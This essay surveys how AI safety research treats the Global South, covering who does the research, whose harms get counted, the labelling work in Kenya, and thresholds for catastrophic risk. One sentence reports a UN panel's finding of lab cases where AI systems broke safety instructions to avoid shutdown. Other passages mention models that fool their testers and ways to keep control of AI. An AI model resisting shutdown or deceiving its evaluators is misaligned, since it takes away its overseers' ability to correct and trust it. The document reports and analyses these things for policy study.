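# The Global South in AI safety research: whose risks are counted and how context changes threat models

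## What does it mean to say that AI safety leaves out the Global South?

AI safety is research, testing and policy meant to keep artificial intelligence systems from causing serious harm. Companies, universities and government bodies in a few rich countries do most of this work, while people use the systems almost everywhere. Since about 2019, a growing number of researchers, many of them from the Global South (roughly, the lower- and middle-income countries of Africa, Asia, Latin America and the Pacific), have argued that this leaves some dangers untested and some losses uncounted. Others answer that the worst dangers of AI are the same for everyone, so it matters little where the research happens.

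A plan to use AI in African clinics illustrates the problem. *Assessing the Case for Africa-Centric AI Safety Evaluations* (Ireri, Abungu and colleagues, 2026) describes a $50 million initiative, announced by the Gates Foundation and OpenAI in January 2026, to bring AI tools to 1,000 primary healthcare clinics in Rwanda and other African countries. OpenAI's policy for severe risks, the Preparedness Framework, tracks three areas: biological and chemical risks, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself. Even if a model passed every test in those areas, a nurse in a rural clinic would not know whether its advice is still correct when translated into Kinyarwanda, or what to do when the power goes out during a consultation. Only 40% of health facilities in sub-Saharan Africa have reliable electricity.

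Some evidence supports the worry about translation. Nigatu, Mehandru and colleagues (2025), in *Viability of Machine Translation for Healthcare in Low-Resourced Languages*, studied the errors a publicly available translation system made on medical material in Amharic and Tigrinya, two languages of the Horn of Africa. Errors were most common where the source sentence contained medical terms, descriptions of procedures, synonyms or figures of speech, or where the word order differed. The researchers tried rewording the sentence before translation and translating through a related language, but neither lowered the clinical risk when the underlying system was poor. Orembo (2026), in *Why the Global AI Safety Agenda Cannot See African Harms*, cites a United Nations scientific panel for a starker case, in which machine translation rendered antibiotics as insecticides.

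The clinics will not necessarily be worse off. The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) also includes more positive findings. Health workers in Rwanda responded well to an AI tool that translated into and out of Kinyarwanda, and studies in Kenya found improved outcomes from similar support in English. Researchers had to study the tools in use to learn this, because tests for bioweapons knowledge would not have shown it.

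### The terms

Authors define the Global South differently. Abungu, Iradukunda and colleagues (2024), in *Why Global South Countries Need to Care About Highly Capable AI*, include more than 130 countries but leave out China, Hong Kong, Macau and Singapore. Excluding China makes a large difference because Chinese and American companies develop almost all the leading general-purpose models. Okolo (2025), in *A new writing series*, prefers "Global Majority", a term that stresses that most people live in these places. She includes the United Arab Emirates, which has put $500 million into AI and has its own family of models, so a claim about what "the South" lacks may be true of Laos but not of the Emirates.

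The meaning of "AI safety" varies just as much. Okolo describes it as research, strategies and policies to make AI systems reliable, keep them in line with human values and prevent serious harm, and she counts biased algorithms among its traditional subjects. *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* (Segun, Adams and colleagues, 2025) uses a broader definition, which Research ICT Africa's *African perspectives are missing from AI safety* (2025) reproduces. That definition covers the security, ethical, socioeconomic, environmental, technical and existential harms of highly advanced AI. The companies' own frameworks for severe risk cover far less. Part of the disagreement is therefore about definitions, which determine, for example, whether an automated welfare system that allows no appeal counts as a failure of AI safety.

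Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. A safety evaluation tests whether an AI system can do, or tends to do, something that could cause serious harm. Ireri and colleagues describe three kinds. Capability tests examine what the model can do, propensity tests examine what it does by default when it has a choice, and control tests examine whether the safeguards hold if the model works against them. They also relay a distinction that matters more for the clinic, between evaluating a model's outputs alone and evaluating how the model affects what people do and decide.

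AI safety institutes are government bodies that test advanced models and study their risks. Orembo writes that they concentrate on a few dangers: help with a chemical or biological attack, hacking, models that fool the people testing them, and unsafe action without human direction. Orembo adds that the institutes have access to the models only because the companies have agreed to it. In September 2025 Research ICT Africa listed institutes in the United States, Britain, the European Union, Japan, Singapore, South Korea and Canada, and none in Africa. India had launched one that January. Kenya takes part in the international network of institutes but has no dedicated institute.

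A threat model describes how a harm could happen by identifying the hazard (the source of danger), the vulnerability (the weakness that lets it do harm) and the exposure (the people or systems it can reach). In the clinic, the hazard might be a wrong dose, the vulnerability might be the lack of a pharmacist to catch it, and the exposure might be everyone who visits that week.

*The AI Risk Spectrum*, a textbook chapter by Grey and Segerie (2025), defines the largest harms in close to the standard way. A catastrophic risk threatens huge numbers of people, about a tenth of the world's population in the chapter's definition, but allows eventual recovery. An existential risk is one from which humanity could never recover its full potential, and extinction is the clearest example. Companies and lawmakers use much lower thresholds for catastrophe. Orembo uses "existential" differently, for slow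 harms such as a credit-scoring system that quietly excludes informal workers from finance. Reading the word in its standard sense would make her claim seem much stronger than it is.

### Four claims that often travel together

The claim that AI safety leaves out the Global South may mean that few people from there do the research, that their losses go uncounted, that the same system is more dangerous there because conditions differ, or that the field works on the wrong risks. Writers tend to slip from one meaning to another. Orembo, for instance, observes that few Southern countries take part in the network of safety institutes and can test imported systems for themselves, and concludes that the risks of using AI there "remain systematically under-measured". She may well be right, but a list of members can't establish that low participation causes risks to be under-measured.

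The absence of people from the Global South can be measured by counting authors, staff, seats and institutes. Okolo puts African researchers' share of publications at AI conferences below 0.05%, though most papers at these conferences are not about safety. Such counts cannot show that the research is worse as a result. People can also object to this absence while agreeing with the field's priorities. *The AI safety conversation is missing 1.4 billion people* is a post on the Effective Altruism Forum by someone who helps run courses in Nigeria on alignment (getting AI systems to pursue what people intend), failures of oversight and catastrophic risk. The post accepts the field's concerns and calls for more Africans to work on them.

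Undercounting is harder to establish than absence. According to the AI Incident Database's *Strengthening AI incident monitoring and reporting in Africa for global AI safety*, African countries accounted for on average about 1.3% of the incidents in the monitor run by the OECD, a club of mostly rich countries, and about 4.2% of the database's own records, between February 2020 and July 2026. Africa has around a sixth of the world's people, so both shares look low. One possible explanation is that people in the Global South use AI much less, as the United Nations panel found, which should mean fewer incidents. Another is that incidents happen but never reach the sources that the databases draw on. The database's staff call the gap structural, which points to the second explanation. Settling the matter would require a count that doesn't depend on the same reports, such as a household survey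 or a review of clinic records, to compare with the databases.

Testing the claim that a system is more dangerous elsewhere requires a different kind of study, one that holds the model fixed and changes the conditions. Orembo separates model risk, which comes from what a model can do, from deployment risk, which comes from how people use it and under which institutions. She argues that a model can pass every frontier evaluation and still do harm in another country because the conditions around it are different. Ireri and colleagues use an existing term, the "portability trap", for cases where a solution that worked in one social setting misleads or harms in another. Such a comparison already exists for language. The United Nations panel reports that models produce unsafe outputs more readily in low-resource languages, which have little digital text for training and testing models, than in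 English.

Local conditions can also work in a system's favour. In India, the panel reports, AI has helped screen more than 600,000 people for diabetic eye disease and saved thousands from preventable blindness, because a care network already existed to treat the patients it flagged. Even where conditions make a mediocre tool more dangerous than it would be in Boston, it may still be better than no care. Sub-Saharan Africa has 1.55 doctors, nurses and midwives per 1,000 people, against the 4.45 that the World Health Organization considers necessary for universal health coverage, so a fair study also has to compare the tool with no care.

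None of this depends on where the testers come from. If half the staff of every safety laboratory came from Lagos or Lima but ran the same tests in English on the same assumptions, the nurse in Rwanda would know no more than before. A team in Toronto could find out what she needs to know by hiring Kinyarwanda speakers.

The remaining charge is that the field works on the wrong risks, and measurement alone can't settle it. Okolo writes that discussions of AI safety have "disproportionately focused on speculative existential risks" and neglected present-day harms. Judging that claim requires a probability for the speculative risks, an estimate of how far extra work would reduce each sort of harm, and an ethical view about how to weigh a small chance of losing everything against smaller losses that are certain. The word "speculative" also fits less well than it did when she wrote it in February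 2025. By July 2026, the United Nations panel could cite laboratory cases in which AI systems violated their safety instructions to avoid a shutdown, and it found that reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous systems are lacking. This evidence falls far short of demonstrating a path to extinction, but critics now have to address it.

### Where the argument came from

The early texts were about ethics and colonial history. In *Decolonial AI*, Mohamed, Png and Isaac (2020) used post-colonial theory to ask how AI developers could take account of the peoples harmed by innovation. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute's *The State of AI Ethics Report Volume 4* (2021) summarized two more: Chinmayi Arun's "AI and the Global South: Designing for Other Worlds", and "The Limits of Global Inclusion in AI Development" by Alan Chan, Chinasa Okolo, Zachary Terner and Angelina Wang. In November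 2023, Britain hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. Okolo calls it a watershed in bringing international attention to safety, and records criticism of it and later summits over who chose the participants and how narrow a range of countries took part. As governments founded institutes to test models in the name of safety, the older question of whose harms count came to apply to what those institutes test.

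African researchers followed with agendas of their own: Abungu and colleagues in 2024, Segun and colleagues in 2025, Ireri and colleagues in 2026, and *Intelligent Cause Prioritisation?* (2026), an analysis of AI policy priorities in Africa. These researchers are a small group. Cecil Abungu is an author of at least three of the four works, and Tegawendé Bissyandé, a co-author of the 2025 agenda, sits on the United Nations panel. Agreement among these works therefore counts for less than agreement among independent researchers would. The group also doesn't divide neatly into people who worry about present harms and people who worry about extinction. Okolo, who objected to the focus on speculative risks in 2025, is a co-author of the 2026 paper on severe risks from frontier AI.

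### The view that the gravest risks are universal

One can accept most of this and still think it secondary. If AI systems escaped human control and caused human extinction, people in Lagos and London would all die. Grey and Segerie explain why some researchers put such outcomes first: humanity cannot learn from an existential catastrophe and build better safeguards afterward, so prevention has to work the first time. These researchers also want work on current harms to continue, which critics sometimes forget. One might then conclude that the location of the research hardly matters as long as somebody finds a way to keep powerful systems under control, since a method that works in California would protect Nairobi as well. On this view, widening participation is worth the time and money only if it makes success more likely.

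Some of the critics' own work supports it. Abungu and colleagues describe six ways in which highly capable AI could harm Southern countries, the last of which extends to human extinction. Ireri and colleagues looked for distinctively African forms of misalignment, in which an AI system pursues something other than what its developers or users intend. They concluded that Africa is more likely to expose universal failures than to produce its own. They point to distributional shift as the mechanism, meaning a difference between the data a model learned from and the conditions in which people use it.

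However, if a hidden flaw tends to appear where conditions are least like the training data, then even a laboratory that cares only about extinction risk has a reason to test in those conditions. The strength of that reason depends on whether such tests reveal flaws that cheaper tests at home would miss.

The argument from shared fate is also limited to extinction, which by definition spares no one. An engineered pandemic or a wave of cyberattacks would leave survivors, but not evenly across countries. The United Nations panel judges the Global South disproportionately vulnerable to the misuse of AI because it has less local resilience and less capacity to limit the damage. Two people could therefore agree on every fact about today's clinics and still disagree about priorities, if one thinks most of the danger lies in extinction and the other expects disasters that some countries would survive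 much better than others.

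## Who does AI safety research, and who is missing?

Whichever disasters deserve priority, the people who study them work mostly in a few countries. The broadest evidence is ETO's *AI safety*, a page of statistics from the Emerging Technology Observatory at Georgetown University. It covers English-language articles from 2019 to 2024 and credits an article to a country if at least one author works for an organisation there. These are the top five:

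| Country | Articles | Share of all articles | Citations per article |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 11,829 | 21% | 48.1 |
| China | 6,772 | 12% | 35.5 |
| Germany | 2,588 | 5% | 32.3 |
| United Kingdom | 2,471 | 4% | 37.8 |
| India | 2,327 | 4% | 13.0 |

No African or Latin American country reaches the top ten, so Brazil, Nigeria and South Africa must each have fewer articles than Japan, which comes tenth with 931. India is the exception in the South. Its yearly output grew almost sixteenfold over the period, though other researchers cite its articles about a quarter as often as American ones. Recent articles have had less time to collect citations, which may explain part of the difference.

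The ranking is more trustworthy than the percentages. ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket*, which describes an earlier edition, explains that ETO trained a machine learning model to pick out articles under a very broad definition of AI safety, and that the model makes mistakes. In that edition, American authors accounted for 30% of about 45,000 articles from 2018 to 2023, or roughly 13,500. Their count is lower in the newer edition, even though it covers a later period and the field is growing, so the sorting or the underlying data must have changed.

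Research on bias in AI, which is closer to what many critics want the field to study, is also concentrated. *Whose fairness?* (2026) counts 1,145 authors in the United States, 241 in China and 64 in India. American authors contributed to about sixteen times as many of the papers it covers as Indian authors did, compared with about five times as many in ETO's data. The two studies chose their papers differently, so the ratios are only loosely comparable, but they give little reason to think that shifting attention from extinction to discrimination would by itself bring in more researchers from the South.

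There is no reliable count of AI safety researchers by country. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* estimates that 600 people worked full-time on technical AI safety in 2025 and 500 on non-technical work, up from 400 in total in 2022. The estimate is based on a list of organisations compiled by one person, who has acknowledged leaving some out.

Fellowship figures can also leave unclear how many participants come from the Global South. MATS, a large training programme that pairs about 120 fellows with mentors in each round, accepts all nationalities. *Apply to MATS Summer 2026* describes roughly half its fellows as international, but that term covers Canadians as well as Kenyans.

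There is also no reliable breakdown of AI safety grants by country. Manifund, a funding platform, describes Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) as the biggest funder of AI safety "by far". Coefficient Giving has spent perhaps $800,000 on building the field in Latin America, across a handful of grants, though this is a rough estimate. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, another large donor, recommended grants to 89 organisations in 2025, but *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* sorts them by cause, not location.

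### Organisations in the Global South

Cecil Abungu, who co-wrote several of the African research agendas, works at the ILINA Program in Kenya. The program mostly studies the severe risks of frontier models, which laboratories in California also study.

The University of Cape Town and the Global Center on AI Governance, a South African research group, launched the African Hub on AI Safety, Peace and Security on 28 September 2025 (Julius, 2025, *UCT leads global conversation on AI safety*). The British government and Canada's International Development Research Centre (IDRC) fund it. According to IDRC, the hub is the twelfth AI laboratory in their African programme and the first to focus on policy and governance. The Global Center on AI Governance's *Annual Report 2025/2026* (2026) mentions a multi-year grant and a staff of 13, who also run university courses and a worldwide index of AI governance.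 The hub's best-known text, the African agenda for AI safety by Segun and colleagues, was published before the hub existed.

In February 2026, at the AI Impact Summit in India, five organisations launched an AI safety research network called the Global South Network for Trustworthy AI. The five organisations are the Global Center, Digital Futures Lab and the Centre for Responsible AI at IIT Madras in India, ITS Rio in Brazil, and International Innovation Corps. Digital Watch's *Towards a Safer South Launching the Global South AI Safety Research Network* (2026) lists five projects planned for the first year: tests of AI in many languages, a classification of harms to women, guidance for governments buying AI, better evaluation methods, and a study of whether AI tools help doctors. Balaraman Ravindran of IIT Madras warned at the launch that several such networks were starting at once and should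 coordinate instead of competing.

Many people in Latin America are interested in AI safety, but the region has few lasting institutions for it. The largest community is probably the Buenos Aires AI Safety Hub, which has a couple of hundred members around the University of Buenos Aires. It runs courses, weekly workshops where members reimplement recent safety papers, and a six-month scholarship with a mentor and a stipend. Two better-known programmes, the Brazilian-founded Condor Camp and the AI Futures Fellowship in Mexico City, have closed. No university in the region has a permanent laboratory for technical safety research, so much of the Buenos Aires group's work is done at hackathons and by volunteers, and projects often stop once a hackathon is over.

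That work is close to what a laboratory in London might produce. Members have studied whether the reasoning a model writes out can reveal misbehaviour, and whether debates between AI systems can help people supervise them. Researchers at the Federal University of Goiás in Brazil instead tested, in Portuguese and English, whether a model's refusal of a harmful request depends on which minority the request targets. More researchers from the South would therefore not necessarily mean a different agenda, although some do choose problems that outsiders had passed over.

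Much of this work also depends on foreign money. British and Canadian aid supports the Cape Town hub, and American philanthropy has paid for most safety programmes in Latin America. This dependence makes local institutions wary of hosting programmes that can look like someone else's agenda, and it makes the programmes fragile. When the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, whose founder was a major donor, collapsed in late 2022, outreach projects across the region lost their funding.

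### How the gap reproduces itself

A promising student in Accra is far from the best-connected mentors, who work for companies and institutes in California and London and recruit partly for experience that is easiest to get near them. The selection process at MATS can disadvantage such students without anyone intending it. MATS's *How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?* (2026) reports 2,210 applications for the summer 2026 round. On the track for experimental research, research skills made up half of an applicant's score, and the programme multiplied that half by 1.0, 0.85 or 0.60 according to how closely the applicant's experience matched the work on offer. Someone with excellent skills but less relevant experience could therefore lose up to a fifth of the total score. Mentors have good reason to want relevant experience, but applicants from a country without safety laboratories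 have fewer chances to get it.

People admitted to fellowships gain contacts as well as training. In a survey reported by MATS (2026), the benefit former fellows named most often was better research skills (32 mentions), followed by a stronger CV (30), professional connections (24) and a mentor's reference (21). The 123 respondents chose to take part and were probably more successful than average. Funding also depends partly on personal contacts. According to Manifund, Coefficient Giving usually finds its grantees through its own research rather than through applications, which favours groups its staff already know about. Coefficient Giving says that it supplies a large share of the field's philanthropy and that other donors could correct its blind spots.

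Visas add delay. *Apply to MATS 8.0* told citizens of countries in the US Visa Waiver Program, most of them rich, to expect an answer in three days. Everyone else needed a business visa, which could take much longer depending on the country. MATS now offers some remote places, which don't require a visa, if the mentor agrees.

The work itself also costs money. A MATS fellow in 2026 received a $15,000 stipend for twelve weeks and $12,000 for computing. A volunteer at a weekend hackathon gets neither, and has no access to the unreleased models that companies share with their staff and chosen partners. *The Differentiated Global South* (Cai and Guan, 2026), a report from Fudan University in Shanghai, argues that the concentration of infrastructure, capital and models raises the price of entry and widens the differences within the South. That fits the contrast between India, which has thousands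 of papers, and countries with hardly any.

English is the field's working language, and ETO's figures would not include a safety paper published only in Portuguese or Spanish. The figures may therefore undercount safety research from the Global South, though nobody has established by how much.

### The people who label harmful content

Counts of AI safety researchers leave out some people in the Global South who already do safety work, such as reading and labelling the examples a model needs to recognise descriptions of abuse. In January 2023, Billy Perrigo of Time reported that OpenAI had hired the outsourcing company Sama for this work. Sama's workers in Kenya labelled passages about child sexual abuse, murder and torture, which OpenAI used to build a filter for ChatGPT. The workers took home about $1.32 to $2 an hour, while OpenAI had agreed to pay Sama $12.50 an hour. All four workers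 Perrigo interviewed said the material had scarred them mentally.

Sama replied that workers could earn up to $3.74 an hour after tax, that the $12.50 also covered its other costs, and that counselling was available. OpenAI confirmed the workers had contributed to its filter and said Sama was responsible for their pay and mental health care. Sama ended the work in February 2022, eight months early. In July 2023, former workers petitioned Kenya's parliament to investigate. The wages are from 2021 and 2022, so they are poor evidence of what labellers earn now.

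These workers applied categories that others had written, and the job gave them no say in what the filter should catch, so it would be a stretch to call them missing researchers. *The Limits of Global Inclusion in AI Development* (2021) raises a related concern about inclusion in datasets and research laboratories: if the main players in AI are outside the South, most of the profit will be too, and the knowledge of local conditions needed to use the technology ethically may be as well. Labellers have read thousands of borderline cases, which gives them knowledge that most authors of safety papers lack. They could identify the cases that the categories don't fit, if their employers asked them and published the answers.

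### Whose harm do the papers mention?

Author counts reveal little about whom the research concerns. In *Whose Safety?*, Silva (2026), writing with Serena Oduro of the Data & Society Research Institute, examined whether AI safety research addresses harm to Black people. The study covers 69,290 papers accepted at ten leading conferences on machine learning, language technology and AI ethics between 2020 and 2025. Language models sorted the papers by title and abstract and identified 2,182 about safety. Eight of those mentioned race, six only in passing, and none named Black or African-diaspora communities. About 11% of the safety papers mentioned harm to people or social groups, compared with 78% of the ethics papers.

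The definitions account for part of this result. Silva used a narrow definition of safety, taken from companies' frameworks and the field's research agendas, and classified work on social bias in language models as ethics unless it treated bias mainly as a safety problem of frontier models. Silva acknowledges that this choice creates some of the separation between the categories, and offers three checks meant to be independent of them. One of these, how often safety papers mention race, still depends on which papers count as safety papers. A better check is the wording of the 254 papers focused on race, regardless of category. Only three of them described the harm in safety terms.

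The study would also miss a paper that discusses race only in its main text, and it excluded workshops, journals, preprints and company reports, where much safety work appears. One author settled the cases where two language models disagreed, so the study doesn't measure how much human readers would agree. These limits make the finding of "none" less certain, but the study would have to have missed a great many papers for the overall pattern to reverse.

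Silva also found that only 28 of the safety papers, or 1.3%, were mainly about biological risk, dangerous capabilities, deception by models or keeping control of them. Most were about how models work internally, how to attack them or how to train them to behave. Many of the researchers may still have catastrophe in mind. But the finding complicates the usual criticism of the field, because papers directly about catastrophe are too few to explain the lack of papers about Black communities.

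Race and geography are also separate questions. A study of how software treats African American English concerns race but does not cover the Global South. A paper on controlling AI systems by a Kenyan researcher would add to the South's presence in the field without mentioning race. Silva's count includes 42 papers mainly about Global South or decolonial perspectives, but that topic existed only within the ethics category, so no safety paper could be assigned to it.

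### What absence can prove

Low participation makes blind spots more likely, but each suspected one has to be checked. Researchers did so in several papers in Silva's sample and found that tools for removing toxic language, and training meant to improve models' behaviour, harmed racialised users, especially speakers of African American English. These papers were published as ethics research, so the harm was known even though it received little attention in the safety literature. The two fields had failed to communicate, and more research on the same harm would not have fixed that.

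Other suspected blind spots still need testing. At the launch of the Global South network, Rachel Sibande of the Gates Foundation pointed out that the local words for a pregnant woman's waters breaking can translate literally as "thrown away water", so an AI system might miss an emergency. Chenai Chair of the Masakhane African Language Hub suggested that a farming tool with a male voice could provoke violence against women in some households. Researchers could easily check Sibande's example by giving the phrase to a medical chatbot in the relevant languages and having midwives judge its advice. Testing Chair's concern would require a field study comparing homes that received different voices, with safeguards for the women taking part.

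## How large and how sudden must a loss be to count as a catastrophe?

If a medical chatbot misread "thrown away water" and a woman died in labour, her death would fall far below every threshold that companies and lawmakers use for catastrophic AI risk. Those thresholds influence which dangers a developer looks for before releasing a model. They range from just over fifty deaths or serious injuries to the highest figure in the academic literature, a quarter of the world's population, or about two billion people.

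### The thresholds in use

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, its policy on severe risks, covers harm on the scale of thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. OpenAI says it set the bar high so that the worst risks would get attention in proportion to their size, and that its other safeguards deal with smaller harms. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to show how it complies with new rules in California and the European Union, covers risks of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in property damage from a single incident. The dollar amounts in OpenAI's two definitions differ by a factor of at least a hundred.

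Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, no longer uses general figures to define catastrophic risk. In February 2026, Ireri and colleagues reported its threshold as thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage that a model directly caused and that could not have happened without it. Anthropic rewrote the policy that month. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) now uses "catastrophic risk" for the most severe potential harms, such as existential threats or "fundamental destabilization of global systems".

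Anthropic uses COVID-19 as a yardstick for damage from new chemical and biological weapons. The February version of its document was concerned with damage far beyond that of the pandemic, while in the July version comparable damage is enough. The general definition of a catastrophe has no number, which makes it hard to apply to a single country. The collapse of Kenya's economy would be a disaster for more than 50 million people, but it might not cause global instability.

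The American state laws are stricter. California's SB-53 applies to a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. New York originally set its threshold at 100 people. Legislators have since lowered it to more than 50, according to the law firm Cooley's summary, *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). The amended law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

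The amended text of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* also restricts the kind of event that counts. The harm must arise from a single incident in which a model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, escapes the control of its developer or user, or acts without meaningful human oversight in a way that amounts to a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft. Suppose a translation fault led to wrong doses in Rwandan clinics and 60 patients died. The death toll would exceed the threshold of fifty people, and the definition doesn't require victims to live in New York. But the deaths would not count, even if the threshold were lowered further, because they involved no weapon, crime or escape from control.

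Researchers who study global catastrophes use much higher thresholds. Ireri and colleagues take three definitions from a review by Sundaram and Mani: 10 million deaths or $10 trillion in losses, the death of 10% of the world's population, and the death of 25%. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, gives several million deaths as an example and also counts severe disruption of the global social and political order. The table compares these definitions with Ireri and colleagues' proposed alternative, which ties economic loss to a country's gross domestic product (GDP).

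| Definition | People | Economic loss |
|---|---|---|
| California and New York laws | More than 50 dead or seriously injured | More than $1 billion in property damage |
| OpenAI's own policy | Thousands dead or gravely injured | Hundreds of billions of dollars |
| Anthropic's policy since February 2026 | No general figure | No general figure |
| Ireri and colleagues | Thousands dead or gravely injured | 5% of the country's GDP |
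| Chin | Several million dead, for example | No figure |
| Research on global catastrophes | 10 million dead, or 10% or 25% of the world's population | $10 trillion, as an alternative to 10 million deaths |

Some of the variation in thresholds is reasonable, because they serve different purposes. A researcher who compares nuclear war with pandemics needs a definition that leaves out ordinary disasters. New York's legislators wanted developers to report serious incidents to the state within 72 hours, and a threshold of ten million deaths would be useless for that. But all the monetary thresholds in use are absolute amounts, the same for a country with an annual GDP of trillions of dollars as for one with a GDP of less than a billion.

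### A threshold that depends on the size of the economy

Ireri and colleagues compare how a $200 billion disaster would affect Kenya and Britain. Kenya's GDP is about $130 billion, so the loss would be roughly 150% of a year's output. It would exhaust Kenya's $10 billion in foreign reserves, threaten the currency and probably require decades of international support. Britain's GDP is about $3.6 trillion, so the same loss would be about 6% of a year's output. Britain has $175 billion in reserves and could borrow the rest, and insurers would pay for much of the damage.

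Damage confined to Kenya could reach the hundreds of billions in OpenAI's definition only if it exceeded everything the country produces in a year, and most African economies are smaller than Kenya's. This holds even though the details of the example are open to question. Governments don't normally pay for disasters by emptying their foreign reserves, and the cost of destroyed buildings and roads differs from lost annual income.

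OpenAI's definition would still cover a disaster that killed thousands of Kenyans, since either deaths or damage is enough. The proportional rule therefore matters most for events that ruin a country's economy but kill fewer people, such as a cyberattack that shut down its banks and mobile payments for weeks. Under the proposal, such an attack would count in Kenya once it cost about $6.5 billion.

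That figure is well above the $1 billion in the American laws. In any country with a GDP of more than $20 billion, 5% of GDP exceeds $1 billion, so the proportional rule sets a higher monetary threshold than California's. It sets a lower one only for smaller economies. São Tomé and Príncipe, whose GDP of about $822 million is the lowest in Africa, would have a threshold of around $40 million, whereas a loss of $1 billion would exceed its entire annual output. The comparison is rough because the American laws count only property damage, while Ireri and colleagues count economic loss more generally.

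In rich countries, the rule would defeat its own purpose by excluding some very large losses. American GDP is around $30 trillion, so the 5% threshold would be $1.5 trillion. A cyberattack that cost the United States $1 trillion would be a severe harm under OpenAI's policy but not under the proportional rule. Ireri and colleagues designed the rule for African risks, so this isn't a problem for their use of it. But a company that wanted one standard for the whole world would have to change it, and could set the threshold at 5% of a country's GDP or a fixed sum, whichever was lower.

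Deaths are a harder case because Ireri and colleagues don't adjust the death threshold for population. Two thousand deaths would be nearly 1% of the people of São Tomé and Príncipe, but fewer than one in 100,000 Nigerians. A fixed threshold is defensible because a life is worth the same everywhere, unlike a dollar, which matters more in a poor country. If the threshold rose with population, more Nigerians than São Toméans would have to die for an event to count as severe. However, the monetary threshold was adjusted because small economies struggle to recover, and that reason applies to deaths too. An island country that lost 2,000 people in a month might lose many of its doctors and officials.

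To choose the figure for deaths, Ireri and colleagues looked at recent political violence in Africa:

- In November 2020, attacks in the Ethiopian town of Axum killed hundreds of civilians in about 24 hours.
- Boko Haram fighters killed between 150 and 2,000 people in the Nigerian town of Baga within five days.
- The crisis after Côte d'Ivoire's 2010 election cost at least 3,000 lives in five months.
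- Burundi's political crisis of 2015 cost an estimated 700 to 1,000 lives within a year.

They concluded that the concentration of deaths matters as well as the number, and that a loss should count if it involves thousands of deaths or grave injuries over months, or hundreds within weeks. Burundi's crisis would apparently meet neither test. The shorter definition they recommend to evaluators omits the second test, so it would exclude Axum and perhaps Baga. The omission is probably an oversight, but it should be fixed before others adopt the definition.

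A threshold of 5% of GDP would be a different sum in each of Africa's 54 countries, and Kenya's would be about 160 times that of São Tomé and Príncipe. Laboratories can't test a model against this threshold directly, because tests measure what a model can do and someone then has to estimate what that would cost. It would be more practical to choose a scenario, such as a long failure of mobile payments, estimate the losses, and list the countries where they would exceed 5% of GDP.

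A national threshold can also miss losses spread across borders. An attack on a bank that operates across West Africa might cost eight countries 4% of GDP each, a regional disaster that would cross no national threshold. GDP also largely excludes what subsistence farmers grow for themselves, so the ruin of a poor rural region could barely reduce it. Ireri and colleagues describe the exact percentage as debatable and expect to revise it if it misses extreme cases. These cases suggest that they should also revise the unit, so that losses to a region could count.

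### Suddenness and the "but-for" test

Ireri and colleagues require a severe AI risk to meet two conditions besides size. The harm must be sudden, meaning that it seems discontinuous with what came before, and it must be one that would not have happened without frontier AI. The second condition borrows from liability law, in which courts ask whether an injury would have occurred without the defendant's act. Both conditions are meant to direct scarce money and staff to the dangers where work on AI would prevent the most harm.

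The American laws require less. Under New York's definition, a model need only "materially contribute" to the deaths. The difference would matter if, for example, a militia used a chatbot to write incitement in several local languages before a massacre. The chatbot might well have contributed, but it would be much harder to show that thousands would have lived without it, because militias have organised massacres without AI many times. Yet Ireri and colleagues want evaluators to test whether models can produce exactly this kind of incitement. They also state their condition in two ways. In one place the harm must be possible only because of frontier AI, and in another AI need only be more likely than not responsible. Only the second, weaker version would reliably cover their own example.

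The requirement that a loss be sudden excludes more. Ireri and colleagues, for example, would treat 1,000 deaths over a decade as a social effect of AI that calls for different methods of study. This approach could exclude large losses. If an AI tool caused one extra death a year in each of 1,000 clinics, 5,000 people would die in five years, but no single month would look unusual. The proposal also accepts deaths spread over months and rejects deaths spread over a decade without setting a cutoff between them.

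Ireri and colleagues assume that people can manage and recover from slow harm more easily than from sudden harm. This is often true if someone notices the slow harm. A hospital system with good records might detect the extra deaths within a year and withdraw the tool. But they report that only around 1% of the world's health data comes from African countries, so in many of the places they are concerned with, a slow harm could continue for much longer than it would in Britain. Suddenness therefore helps identify which dangers can overwhelm a government, but it is a poor guide to which ones will go uncorrected.

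### Slow and regional harm as existential

Other critics start from slow harm. Singh and Vale argue in their 2021 essay, *Existentially Adverse Outcomes from AI in the Global South*, that people in the South already face military, economic and environmental dangers from AI "of equivalent magnitude and moral significance" to the ones researchers fear from superintelligence.

The military danger comes from weapons that select targets with some autonomy, which Northern countries develop and mostly use in the South. Singh and Vale cite United Nations experts who reported the use of such weapons against retreating forces in Libya, and research on civilian deaths from drones going back to 2012. Their economic example is call centres, where chatbot use had risen from under 10% of the time before the pandemic to almost 25%, and could reach 35% by the end of 2021, according to press reports from that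 year. This threatened jobs in countries such as the Philippines that have weak social safety nets. The environmental danger comes from mining materials for AI hardware and from the electronic waste that rich countries send abroad.

These are real harms, but the essay doesn't estimate how many people they would kill or impoverish, so only argument supports the claim of equal magnitude. Some of the evidence is also only loosely related to AI, since human operators flew the drones in the early research and AI accounts for only part of the world's electronic waste.

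The theoretical support is stronger. Singh and Vale draw on *Governing Boring Apocalypses* (2018), in which Hin-Yan Liu, Kristian Lauta and Matthijs Maas argued that researchers concentrate too much on dramatic hazards such as asteroids. Liu and his colleagues argued that whether a danger is existential also depends on how vulnerable and exposed a society is, and that a series of undramatic failures could add up to an existential catastrophe. Atoosa Kasirzadeh has since applied a similar idea to AI by dividing existential risk into two types. A decisive risk is a single overwhelming event, such as a takeover by a superintelligent system. An accumulative risk builds up as many smaller harms weaken institutions, until a shock that society could once have absorbed causes a collapse it can't recover from.

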